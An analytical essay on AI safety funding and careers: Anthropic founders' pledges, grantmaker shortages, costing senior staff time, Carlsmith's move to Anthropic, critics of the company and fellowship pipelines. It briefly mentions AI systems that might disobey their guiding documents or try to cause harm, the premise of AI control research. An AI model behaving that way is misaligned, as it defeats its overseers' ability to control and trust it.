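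Even the money already given is large compared with existing funders' spending. The low estimate for August, $2.7 billion, is more than twice the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI and biosecurity in all of 2026. The founders' pledge is worth 14 times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the same pledge was worth $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The pledge's value tripled in eight months without anyone promising more, and it could fall as quickly.

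More of the money will become available in stages. According to the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, staff and some other shareholders, but not the founders, can sell up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days. Much larger blocks of shares can be sold after the company's results in 2027. Donors may then put their gifts in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let them take the tax deduction at once but pay out only when they recommend a grant, which can be years later.

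Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The first commitment from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is for research on how AI affects workers. The treasury secretary said one founder plans to donate to a US government savings scheme for children, KSL reports. If the founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.1 billion a year. It would need 112 more grantmakers if each handled $10 million a year, at least doubling Hazell's count, or 22 more if each handled $50 million.

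### The case for an extreme bottleneck

lukeprog's appeal for applicants in May 2026 made the strongest case that grantmakers are scarce. He expected a new one to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one grantmaker fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. When a strong candidate turned down an offer, the usual result was an empty post. Mendel had been in that position himself. When Coefficient Giving offered him his job, it told him that it had nobody else left to ask.

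These sums are much larger than the value a grantmaker adds, because money left unspent for a year can still be granted later. If the delay makes $30 million do 15% less good, the loss is equivalent to $4.5 million, or less if colleagues would have made some of the grants anyway. The loss could be far greater if the important decisions about AI come within two or three years, and lukeprog's team has been shifting towards active grantmaking because it thinks time is getting shorter.

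Scott Alexander, who had stopped urging friends to answer such appeals, thought this one should have specified what kind of people were needed. Hazell had told him that the people in shortest supply were "relatively senior", with perhaps six or more years of experience. lukeprog disagreed because recent graduates had done well on his team. Hazell then explained that grantmakers didn't need to be senior, but that senior people were much harder to find.

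The hiring round supports Alexander. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline because it had too few applications, and the advertisement strongly encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply. An applicant later posted their rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. The organisation wanted to fill at least ten posts, so it had up to 150 applicants for each. According to the email, the best candidates already knew the field and had proposed good projects of their own. If few of the 1,500 could do the job, which may well be true, the advertisement should have described the kind of person who could.

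Alexander also named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to give away millions to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

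lukeprog gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might want other funders so as not to depend on one, or its next project might be good but below Coefficient Giving's standard. Hiring grantmakers would help with neither. But he also said that some organisations were waiting in a queue, and that his staff couldn't check every few months whether a recent grantee could use more. More grantmakers would fix that.

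### Whether 28 workers per grantmaker is too few

Another commenter on the post tried to answer the question by comparing the number of workers with the number of grantmakers. Extending McAleese's count to 2026 gives about 1,400 people working on AI safety, and Hazell's estimate suggests about 50 grantmakers, or about 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations. The commenter thought a grantmaker could handle far more than that. Many of the 1,400 also don't need grants, because they work for companies or governments.

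A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio was the wrong measure anyway because grantmakers bring people into the field. The grantmaker argued for counting the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. The commenter answered that this might be nearly everyone, and that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some of the grantmakers should obviously do something else.

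The ratio leaves out the time grantmakers spend on applicants they turn down, but it is still useful for estimating how much time renewals take. If a grantmaker spends 60 hours a year on each of three organisations, she uses 180 of her 1,330 hours. Looking after existing organisations can't keep 50 people busy, so the case for hiring many more depends on whether they can create good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist.

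The evidence that grantmakers can start good projects consists mostly of successes they chose themselves. Investors are enthusiastic about one of these, the company Theorem, but that doesn't show that it makes AI safer. Another is MATS, which began as a student side project and received $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019. Hazell said that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. A list of every project that grantmakers had tried to start, including the failures, would be much more convincing. One commenter who had found field-building hard wanted to see such evidence before joining, and suspected that the money might do more good in ordinary training programmes.

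### When a senior person becomes a grantmaker

The people best suited to grantmaking usually have other scarce work to do. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney had joined to build a team for US AI policy. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney to take over that part of Muehlhauser's own work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Watney had co-founded and co-led, lost one of its leaders. Most researchers who would suit grantmaking don't want to move into it, according to Mendel, and those who move give up research.

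Suppose a senior researcher whose time is worth $400 an hour is considering a move into grantmaking. She would give up research worth $800,000 a year and need 200 hours of a manager's time, worth another $80,000, so the move would cost $880,000. Suppose also that a dollar granted on time does a dollar's worth of good, and that her grants would be no better than those her colleagues would have made. Her only contribution would then be to get money out a year sooner. The table shows what share of her grants would have to be money that would otherwise have waited for the move to break even.

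| Value lost by waiting a year | If she moves $10 million | If she moves $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never worthwhile | 59% |
| 15% | 59% | 20% |
| 30% | 29% | 10% |

If she moves $30 million and a year's delay costs 15%, becoming a grantmaker is worthwhile as long as a fifth of the money would otherwise have been delayed. That seems quite likely if Coefficient Giving is as short of staff as it says. But if her research is worth three times as much, the threshold rises to 55%. Her grantmaking would be worth more than the table shows if she knows a subject nobody else on the team can judge. A colleague of Mendel's said the team would have made fewer and worse grants in two research areas without Mendel.

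Another drawback is that her grants increase the demand for people like her. At $250,000 per person, $30 million pays for 120 people for a year. If one in ten has to be senior, she needs to find 12 senior people, and she has just left the pool they would come from. If there aren't enough of them, some of the money will pay for teams without good leaders. A grantmaker can ease the shortage by bringing in experienced people from other fields, but persuading an AI safety researcher to leave one nonprofit and start another may only move the shortage to the first nonprofit.

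### Spending less judgement on each dollar

Funders can also try to spend less senior staff time on each grant. The easiest way is to make grants longer. If a grantmaker spends 60 hours a year on each of ten annual renewals, switching to two-year grants saves her 300 hours a year, worth $120,000 at $400 an hour. But suppose each organisation gets $1 million a year and one of the ten stops doing useful work after the first year. Its second $1 million is wasted, an average loss of $500,000 a year over the two-year grant. A ten-hour check on each organisation after 12 months, with the power to stop payment, would avoid most of that loss and still save 250 hours a year.

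Larger grants also save time, because legal and administrative work depends more on the number of grants than on their size. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders have been far too conservative for five years, and that the field should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year over the next two or three years, partly on using AI to do safety work. A bad $100 million grant would waste about as much money as an average Coefficient Giving grantmaker gives away in ten years. A grant of that size would therefore need much more scrutiny than a typical one, though perhaps not a hundred times as much as a $1 million grant.

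Regranting means giving a budget to someone who keeps another job. A reader of Mendel's post had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people with a deep understanding of alignment. Many didn't want to give up research but would have been interested in regranting. Regranting avoids most of the cost in the table above. But the funder still has to assess each person's judgement, which takes about as long for someone who will work ten hours a week as for someone who will work 40. Regrantors may also favour their friends or their own approach to the problem.

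Anthropic employees who choose recipients themselves spare professional grantmakers even more work, but they have a conflict of interest. Transformer reports that critics expect these employees to avoid funding groups that campaign against AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Such a nonprofit would need other donors, no matter how careful its staff were.

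Junior grantmakers cost less but need supervision. Suppose one whose time is worth $60 an hour also uses 400 hours of a manager's time, for a total of $280,000 a year. If he moves $10 million, a fifth of which would otherwise have waited, and delay reduces a grant's value by 15%, he adds $300,000. That barely exceeds his cost, and a single $1 million grant to a useless project would outweigh it. One of lukeprog's readers suggested starting such people on very small grants and giving bigger budgets to those who do well. A beginner with a $200,000 budget can't do much damage by wasting it, and his manager can see how he makes decisions.

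Outside experts can do some of the grantmakers' work. Many other fields use part-time grant reviewers, though in AI it may be hard to find specialists who don't have a stake in the result. Mendel shares some large grants with a generalist who checks things like the board of directors while he focuses on the research. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests separating the design of a project from the choice of who runs it. The Institute for Progress already does this by paying $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the writer doesn't want to carry it out, and then helping to look for a leader. But it is hard to find a founder who believes in someone else's plan. A commenter who had worked with a start-up incubator thought that founding one organisation oneself was usually more effective than getting others to found two.

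Sharing information would be easier than any of these. If Coefficient Giving turns down a good organisation only because it has no time to investigate, it could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary staff might otherwise take the lack of a grant as a bad sign.

### Signs of a shortage and signs of excessive caution

A funder is probably short of grantmakers if good proposals fail because nobody has time to read them properly. Hazell regularly saw this at Coefficient Giving, which also closed a call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking. Other funders can check by recording the reason for every rejection. If 30 of the last 100 rejected proposals looked promising but would have taken too long to investigate, another grantmaker would have plenty to do. If nearly all of them were weak, another grantmaker will help only if she can create better projects.

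Excessive caution can look much like a shortage of grantmakers from outside, since both leave money unspent. If a funder spent 60 hours on each of its last 20 renewals and approved them all for the amount requested, those 1,200 hours changed nothing except perhaps the quality of its advice. A funder whose grants almost never fail is probably turning down too many risky projects.

Unfilled jobs are another warning sign. lukeprog said his organisation keeps a high hiring bar partly because managers' time is scarce, and a reader replied that it should then hire more managers. Mendel expected his team to lower its bar slightly but thought lowering it a lot would do lasting harm. He acknowledged that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. Checking how its rejected finalists have done since would help show whether it is.

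A funder can test its investigations in a similar way. It could take 40 proposals that look good after five hours' reading, fund a random 20 at once, and investigate the other 20 as usual. Two years later, someone who doesn't know which proposals were investigated could judge the results per dollar, counting investigators' time as spending. With so few grants, the test would detect only a large difference, but an investigation that takes weeks of a scarce person's time ought to make one.

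## Choosing projects and employers

A grant pays for a project, but the people who carry it out still give up other work, and good engineers can often find other work that pays extremely well. Ozzie Gooen (2021), in *Opportunity Costs of Technical Talent*, concluded that a technical nonprofit has to either choose projects that create a very large amount of value per person or find useful work for people whose alternatives are weaker.

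Gooen had watched several promising effective altruists leave nonprofits because other jobs paid too well to turn down. They planned to donate the extra income, and he thought effective altruism would gain overall if they did. An engineer with 12 years' experience replied that he had mostly given up independent AI research for the same reason. Inspiring management can make up for lower pay. Friends of Gooen's worked very long hours at SpaceX and Tesla for surprisingly little money because they believed in the companies' aims and the jobs were prestigious. But managers who can inspire engineers like that have even better job offers than the engineers do.

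One reader thought Gooen had overstated the problem, because programmers' pay varies enormously with location and skill, and software projects vary just as much in what they need. A charity that wants a booking page can hire a competent web developer who couldn't get a job at Google. This is a fair objection to a single rule for all technical work, but the web developer also has weaker alternatives, so it mostly shows that useful work for such people is easier to find than Gooen implied.

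### Money against senior time

To compare projects, a director has to count the senior staff time each one takes as well as the money. Say his nonprofit wants a set of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, which he thinks would be worth $500,000. His senior researchers could spend 900 hours writing the tests, with another $60,000 going to computing and junior help. Or he could pay a contractor $300,000, and the senior researchers would spend 100 hours explaining the job and checking the results.

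| Value of a senior hour | Full cost in-house | Gain in-house | Full cost with contractor | Gain with contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $240,000 | $260,000 | $320,000 | $180,000 |
| $300 | $330,000 | $170,000 | $330,000 | $170,000 |
| $400 | $420,000 | $80,000 | $340,000 | $160,000 |
| $600 | $600,000 | −$100,000 | $360,000 | $140,000 |

Hiring the contractor to write the tests costs the nonprofit $240,000 more than writing them in-house but saves 800 hours of senior staff time, so the contractor is the better choice if that time is worth more than $300 an hour. A budget that listed only money would show the in-house version costing a fifth as much, whatever the time was worth. At $600 an hour, the nonprofit would be better off having no tests than writing them itself.

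The flip point rises if the contractor's work is worse or money is scarce. If the contractor's tests would be worth only $400,000, it rises to $425 an hour. If the two versions are equally good but each dollar could do $1.50 worth of good elsewhere, as it might have in the summer of 2023, it rises to $450. In either case, a director who values senior time at $400 an hour should keep the work in-house. He should also compare the hours his last project took with the hours planned, because if the in-house tests take a third longer than expected, they lose $40,000.

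### Services, software, new organisations and big budgets

Whether to outsource a task is usually easy to decide, as GiveWell found with bookkeeping. A nonprofit should hire a payroll company that charges $6,000 a year and saves 60 hours if those hours are worth more than $100 each.

Software is harder to judge because the engineer's time is so expensive. If an engineer who could earn $450,000 a year in industry spends six months building a tool, it costs $225,000 at her market rate. If the tool saves 20 colleagues 30 hours a year each, and their time is worth $200 an hour, it saves $120,000 a year and takes nearly two years to pay for itself, not counting maintenance. If it saves 400 people across the field the same amount of time each, it saves $2.4 million a year and pays for itself in about five weeks. A nonprofit should therefore be reluctant to build software only for its own staff,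 and much more willing to build it for the whole field. Gooen thought effective altruists could make their websites as polished as Apple's if they wanted to, but that it probably wouldn't be worth the cost.

Starting an organisation takes years of a founder's time. Suppose a senior researcher whose work is worth $800,000 a year spends two years on a new nonprofit with a one-in-four chance of success. To make up for her time, the nonprofit would have to produce $6.4 million of value beyond what it spends if it succeeds. It might do this by employing people whom existing organisations turned away for lack of managers. Ten juniors who would otherwise have left the field, each adding $100,000 a year beyond what they cost, would take more than six years to produce that much. She should usually join an existing organisation instead, unless she has a plan that no existing organisation would adopt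 or can bring in managers from outside the field.

Some projects need a lot of money but few people. Running safety experiments on $10 million of computing might take 1,000 senior hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, that time is only about 9% of the total cost, so a better estimate of its value would hardly affect the decision. The director mainly has to judge whether the experiments are worth $11 million. If they are worth $13 million, they produce $3,000 of value per senior hour after subtracting the cost of the computing, compared with about $490 for writing the tests in-house. Projects like this suit a field with more money than experienced people, as long as somebody knows which experiments to run.

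### What one person adds by taking a job

Someone choosing between a nonprofit, an AI company, a government post and earning to give needs to know what difference she would make in each, which may be much smaller than the amount of good work she would do there. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job and saved, say, 95 of the same patients, then five more people live because the first surgeon took it.

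80,000 Hours made this argument central to its early advice but gave it less weight by 2015. One reason was that a skilled post often stays empty if the best candidate turns it down. What the runner-up does next also matters. Suppose a researcher does work worth $800,000 a year at a nonprofit and would do work worth $960,000 on an AI company's safety team, because she would have better models to study. The company's second choice would be 90% as good as her in either job.

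| If she turns the company down | If she accepts | Field's output if she stays | Field's output if she moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hires the runner-up | The runner-up takes her nonprofit post | $1,664,000 | $1,680,000 |
| The company hires the runner-up | The runner-up leaves the field, and her old post stays empty | $1,664,000 | $960,000 |
| The company leaves the post empty | Her old post stays empty | $800,000 | $960,000 |

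Her move costs the field $704,000 a year if the runner-up leaves AI safety, but adds $160,000 if the company had no other candidate. If the runner-up takes her old job, her move makes almost no difference. She can learn a lot about which case applies by asking both employers what they would do without her.

People disagree about how replaceable a safety researcher at an AI company is. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join such a team, notes that far more people want these jobs than the teams can hire, and that the next best candidate may or may not be much worse. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) infers from the companies' high salaries and fast hiring that they are short of skilled people. Both could be true, since a company can be short of engineers overall and still have plenty of applicants for its safety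 team.

The fact that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway is a poor excuse for taking it. An engineer who takes a job making AI models more powerful, which she thinks is dangerous, would probably add to the harm, because the company chose her expecting her to do the job better than the next candidate. 80,000 Hours also thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if it would happen regardless.

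Some effective altruists use replaceability to argue that almost everyone should focus on donating. If the next candidate would be only 10% worse, a researcher earning $100,000 adds $10,000 of value by taking the job. She could give 10% of her salary to an organisation that does ten times as much good per dollar, and so achieve ten times as much. This assumes that her work is worth the same as her salary. If it is worth ten times her salary, as it may be where skilled people are scarce, taking the job adds as much value as the donation, and she can do both.

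### Comparative advantage

The best researcher in a group isn't always the one who should do the research. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* illustrates this with the basketball player LeBron James and his neighbour Kaitlyn. In the example, James can mow his lawn in two hours, and Kaitlyn would need four. James could earn $30,000 from a television commercial in his two hours, while Kaitlyn could earn $50 at McDonald's in her four. James mows faster, but Kaitlyn gives up far less by mowing, so she has the comparative advantage in mowing.

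80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* applies comparative advantage to a community that needs some people to do direct work and others to earn to give. In a made-up version, Ana could do research worth $300,000 a year or donate $250,000 a year from a job in finance. Ben could do research worth $250,000 or donate $50,000. If there is only one research post, the field gets a total of $350,000 a year when Ana takes it and $500,000 when Ben does. Ana should therefore go into finance, even though she is the better researcher.

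If there are posts for both and money to pay them, they should both do research, which would be worth $550,000. If the field has so much money that an extra dollar does less than 25 cents' worth of good, Ana should take the research post even if it is the only one. An engineer who decided to earn to give in 2023 should therefore reconsider if the donations expected from Anthropic's staff arrive.

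### Putting a number on a safety career

A University of Pennsylvania student used a chain of guesses to estimate that a junior safety researcher's work is worth as much as donating $5.1 million a year to global health. The student assumed that someone graduating in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AI could do the research. Because beginners produce less than experienced people, those years would add the equivalent of 1.7 average years of research to the field's total of about 15,000. Each doubling of that total would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5%. The student counted only 30% of the result, because somebody else might have done the work, and estimated that 90 billion people were at stake, most of them not yet born.

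Nobody has measured the 5% or the 30%. The table changes one assumption at a time and scales the student's result in proportion.

| Assumption | Value of a year's work |
|---|---|
| The student's original figures | $5.1 million |
| The chance of catastrophe is 25%, not 0.75% | $170 million |
| Only the 8 billion people alive today count | $450,000 |
| 10% of the work would not have happened otherwise, not 30% | $1.7 million |
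| The research has a 40% chance of doing as much harm as it was meant to do good | $1 million |

One critic of the calculation thought nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past research had done harm and how to avoid repeating it.

Someone choosing between two safety employers, or between doing safety research and donating to it, needs to know how much she would get done, who would do it otherwise and whether it might do harm. She can learn something about all of these from people who already do the work. The chance of catastrophe and the number of people at stake make the most difference to the total value of safety work, but they cancel out when she compares these options.

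One effective altruist guessed at an engineer's value in terms of safety funding rather than donations to global health. While FTX was still making grants, they said they would rather AI safety gain a software engineer as good as the median at Google than have FTX's fund gain $1 million a year, but would prefer $10 million to the engineer. They based this on a couple of extremely uncertain estimates. If the guess was roughly right, an engineer who could donate $200,000 a year would have done more good in a safety job, provided she could get one.

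### What Open Philanthropy lost and Carlsmith gained

Many experienced people have chosen to join Anthropic. One observer who keeps a spreadsheet guesses that the company employs about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, weighted by ability, though another person doubted the figure. The best public account of such a move is Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

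Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs about AI behind its grants. The team published long reports on when powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might then improve and how it might cause a catastrophe. It wrote them so that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong. When a funder loses the people who write such reports, both its staff and outsiders find it harder to check its assumptions.

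The team also shrank because people left for organisations other than Anthropic. Tom Davidson had already gone to the research organisation Forethought and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra now works at METR. All three left Open Philanthropy but stayed in the field.

At Anthropic, Carlsmith helps write the constitution, a document that describes how the company's AI model, Claude, should think and behave. He expected to influence a widely used AI system directly and to learn how an AI company works after years of writing about such companies from a distance. He acknowledged that if the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, it may matter little what the documents say. He still thought the job was worth trying, because even an obedient system could do great harm if its instructions were bad, and because he was unusually well suited to the work.

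Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He believed that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. But he thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, since it could study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models and support regulation. He would have considered the job even if he had thought otherwise, because he believed a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. One reader of his essay replied that it was a complete argument for *not* working at Anthropic.

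He was least sure about the opportunity cost and chose not to discuss it in detail. He expected that if he left, it would probably be because he could do better work elsewhere. He also thought Anthropic might already have too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He was willing to add to that concentration because this particular job was better at Anthropic than anywhere else.

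He also took seriously the possible limits on his writing and the conflict of interest from owning company shares. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and that he needed approval only for writing about his work there. A commenter on the essay asked why someone whose judgement might affect whether Anthropic trains or releases a model would accept shares that could lose value if he advised against it. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own security and freedom. Other commenters thought that having all one's friends and colleagues believe in the company might distort a person's views more than shares do.

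It is hard to tell how much he has achieved. Claude's constitution runs to 23,000 words, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, but outsiders can't know what it would have contained without him.

### The split with former allies

By November 2026, Anthropic's relations with people who had once supported it were much worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. Among them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Former employees and others familiar with the company said it had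 at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 staff.

Anthropic replied that it had stayed true to its aims and was showing that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push rivals to compete on safety. Critics dispute this. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The center objected that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It also accused the company of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so not every signature is evidence of what safety researchers think.

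The dropped commitment matters most to someone considering a job there, because staff could have held the company to it. The seven founders also control 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, so an employee who wants to change the company's course has to persuade them. The columnist had heard from former employees that the prevailing view of AI's dangers was hard to contradict. 80,000 Hours advises against taking such a job mainly to influence the company's culture, and several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 after failing to influence its culture.

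*AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* raises the possibility that some safety researchers would do more good at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. One reply was that Anthropic may be much easier to influence, because DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic. Even if so, the tenth safety researcher at DeepMind might add more than the hundredth at Anthropic, but through research rather than by changing the company.

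Even a safety job can have harmful side effects. In the earlier example, her work may make the company's products easier to sell, and her presence may reassure the public more than it should. The move added $160,000 worth of value a year if the company would otherwise have left the post empty. If her work also did more than $160,000 worth of harm a year by speeding up AI, she should have stayed at the nonprofit.

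### Influencing a company from outside

People can also influence AI companies without working for them. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and AI companies later took it up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. At $400 an hour and 40 hours a week, their time was worth about $700,000. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic also decides how much access METR gets, which makes it harder for METR to act as a check on the company.

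Coxon influenced the public debate more by leaving than most employees do by staying. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). People paid attention partly because Coxon had worked there, and the next researcher to resign may get less attention.

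Experience at an AI company can also be useful in government. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. A government post pays less than a company one, but an official who understands AI may be hard to replace if the other candidates have never worked on it. Governments and independent evaluators may be wary of applicants who still own shares in an AI company, so anyone who hopes to move to one of these employers later should find out when she could sell her shares before she joins the company.

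High pay makes a job harder to leave, particularly when employees receive some of their shares only after several years. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. A researcher who follows his example could live on a nonprofit salary and, before she starts, list what would make her resign. She could give the list to a friend outside the company and review it with them once a year. If the company has done something on the list and she wants to cross it off, the friend should ask what she has learned since she wrote it, other than the price of her shares.

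## Deciding whom the field should recruit and train

When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit for an AI company, the nonprofit can replace her only if somebody has already trained or recruited another person with similar skills. Funders and training programmes decide whom the field trains and recruits, often years before the vacancy appears.

### Shortages by role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the fullest guide to what the field lacks. It reviews about three years of published material on hiring, up to April 2026. Its author had only four months' exposure to AI safety, but took advice from people who knew the field better. A bigger problem is that much of the material comes from MATS and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, so two articles that agree may be repeating the same few people's opinions.

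| Role | What seems to be short | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior people who can set a direction and mentor others | Fairly good: interviews with many employers, and job advertisements that fit |
| Research management | People who want to manage research at all | Moderate: employers agree, but nobody has counted |
| Security | Experts in protecting AI systems from theft and attack | Moderate: a 2023 survey and newer job advertisements |
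| Policy | People who understand both AI and government, and experienced political operators | Weak: an old survey and unpublished data |
| Operations | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Moderate: interviews, many of them unpublished |
| Field-building | People who know what the field needs next | Weak: mostly reports from people who run training programmes |
| Leadership | Possibly directors | Anecdote |
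| Founding | Unclear | Almost none either way |

Safety organisations advertise mostly for experienced people, in both technical and other jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight organisations on 17 June. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, and only 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. But if senior jobs take longer to fill, they stay listed for longer, so a count on a single day exaggerates their share.

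Research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. But a job can be hard to fill without being worth its salary, and it is unclear whether this one always is. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor at MATS valued a research manager's help at $3,000 and the median fellow valued it at $1,000. At those values, a manager who supported ten fellows and their three mentors would produce $19,000 of value in a ten-week programme. At $150,000 a year, the manager would cost nearly $29,000 over the same period. This comparison may understate the role's value, since the averages may be well above the medians and MATS had only just introduced the role.

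Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills, but very few programmes teach them. The review favours creating more such programmes, though it is uncertain how much AI models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos will change security work.

Of the large groups of jobs, policy has the least evidence. The most detailed public source dates from 2023, before governments and AI companies hired much of their present policy staff. Location and nationality also limit which policy jobs a candidate can fill. Someone with a US security clearance can't fill a vacancy in Brussels, so a programme can train enough people in total and still leave too few candidates for the jobs in one capital.

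Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. Programme managers are harder to hire because they need to know what the programme is for. A head of operations is the hardest to hire, because the candidates tend to be either juniors who share the organisation's aims or experienced people who don't. Leaving that job vacant can delay everyone else's work, since a nonprofit with nobody to run its payroll and recruitment may have to postpone hiring researchers.

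A shortage of directors would be hard to see, because when a nonprofit can't find one, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the only visible sign is that she publishes less. Leaders at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit, but they were thinking of effective altruism as a whole. No incubator seems to have reported a shortage of good founders.

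### Where the fellows go

Research fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Programmes for other roles, such as operations, communications and field-building, expect to train about 300.

Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Acceptance rates elsewhere may have barely changed in two years because places have grown along with interest, according to a rough guess in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* Pivotal, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

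These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each sent ten applications for 2,250 places, the programmes would accept 2.25% of applications, but up to 22.5% of the people would get in.

MATS has become choosier about mentors too, accepting all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. That is odd if mentors are what the field lacks most. Perhaps most of those it rejected were too junior or worked on topics it already covered, or perhaps it lacked the money for more fellows. If MATS published its reasons, other programmes could recruit any good mentors it had no room for.

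The usual estimate is that 80% of fellows stay in the field. MATS reports this figure for its own alumni, and Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports it for nine fellowships. Clay used AI tools and his own judgement to decide from 647 LinkedIn profiles who still worked on AI safety, and he calls the result preliminary. He estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship. If only half of the missing alumni stayed, the true figure is between 60% and 65%.

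Even that would be high for the 2026 fellows. If 80% of 2,000 stayed, they would need 1,600 jobs. A field of 3,000 people would have to grow by more than half in a year to employ them, whereas McAleese's curve for technical staff rises by 21%. Some fellows will go on to another fellowship, as 11% of Clay's sample did, and others will get grants to work alone. But past cohorts were much smaller, so their success is weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of people finish at once.

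### Whether research programmes leave nobody to run things

*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* objects that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, although most people in the field agree that research isn't its most neglected career. Fellowships select for research skills, and they are how newcomers learn the field and meet people who will vouch for them. A good organiser who can't write a research proposal therefore misses the training and the references. Many students who run university AI safety groups would make natural field-builders but choose research because it pays better and the next step is clearer. When organisations grow and need managers, few people have prepared for the job.

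People about to launch a programme for generalists reported that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract hundreds of applications but at most five people who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include knowing a good deal about AI safety, so part of the shortage comes from how employers define "qualified", and an employer who dropped that requirement might find more than five.

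The training numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The same people estimate that a few thousand people do research and a few hundred do everything else. Relative to the number of jobs, at least as many people are trained for the other work (300 for a few hundred jobs) as for research (2,250 for a few thousand).

New programmes may also be aimed at the wrong level. Eight interviews with AI safety organisations suggested that motivated junior generalists are plentiful but experienced ones are scarce. A three-month residency can teach a recent graduate to run a workshop, but it can't make her a head of operations. One such residency, planned for 15 to 30 people, ran from June to August 2026. Its organisers hoped to place most of its job-seekers within a year, so its results will come in summer 2027 at the earliest.

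Research programmes do produce some leaders. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations or companies, and one told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn programme (MATS, 2026). This evidence doesn't show that former researchers run organisations well.

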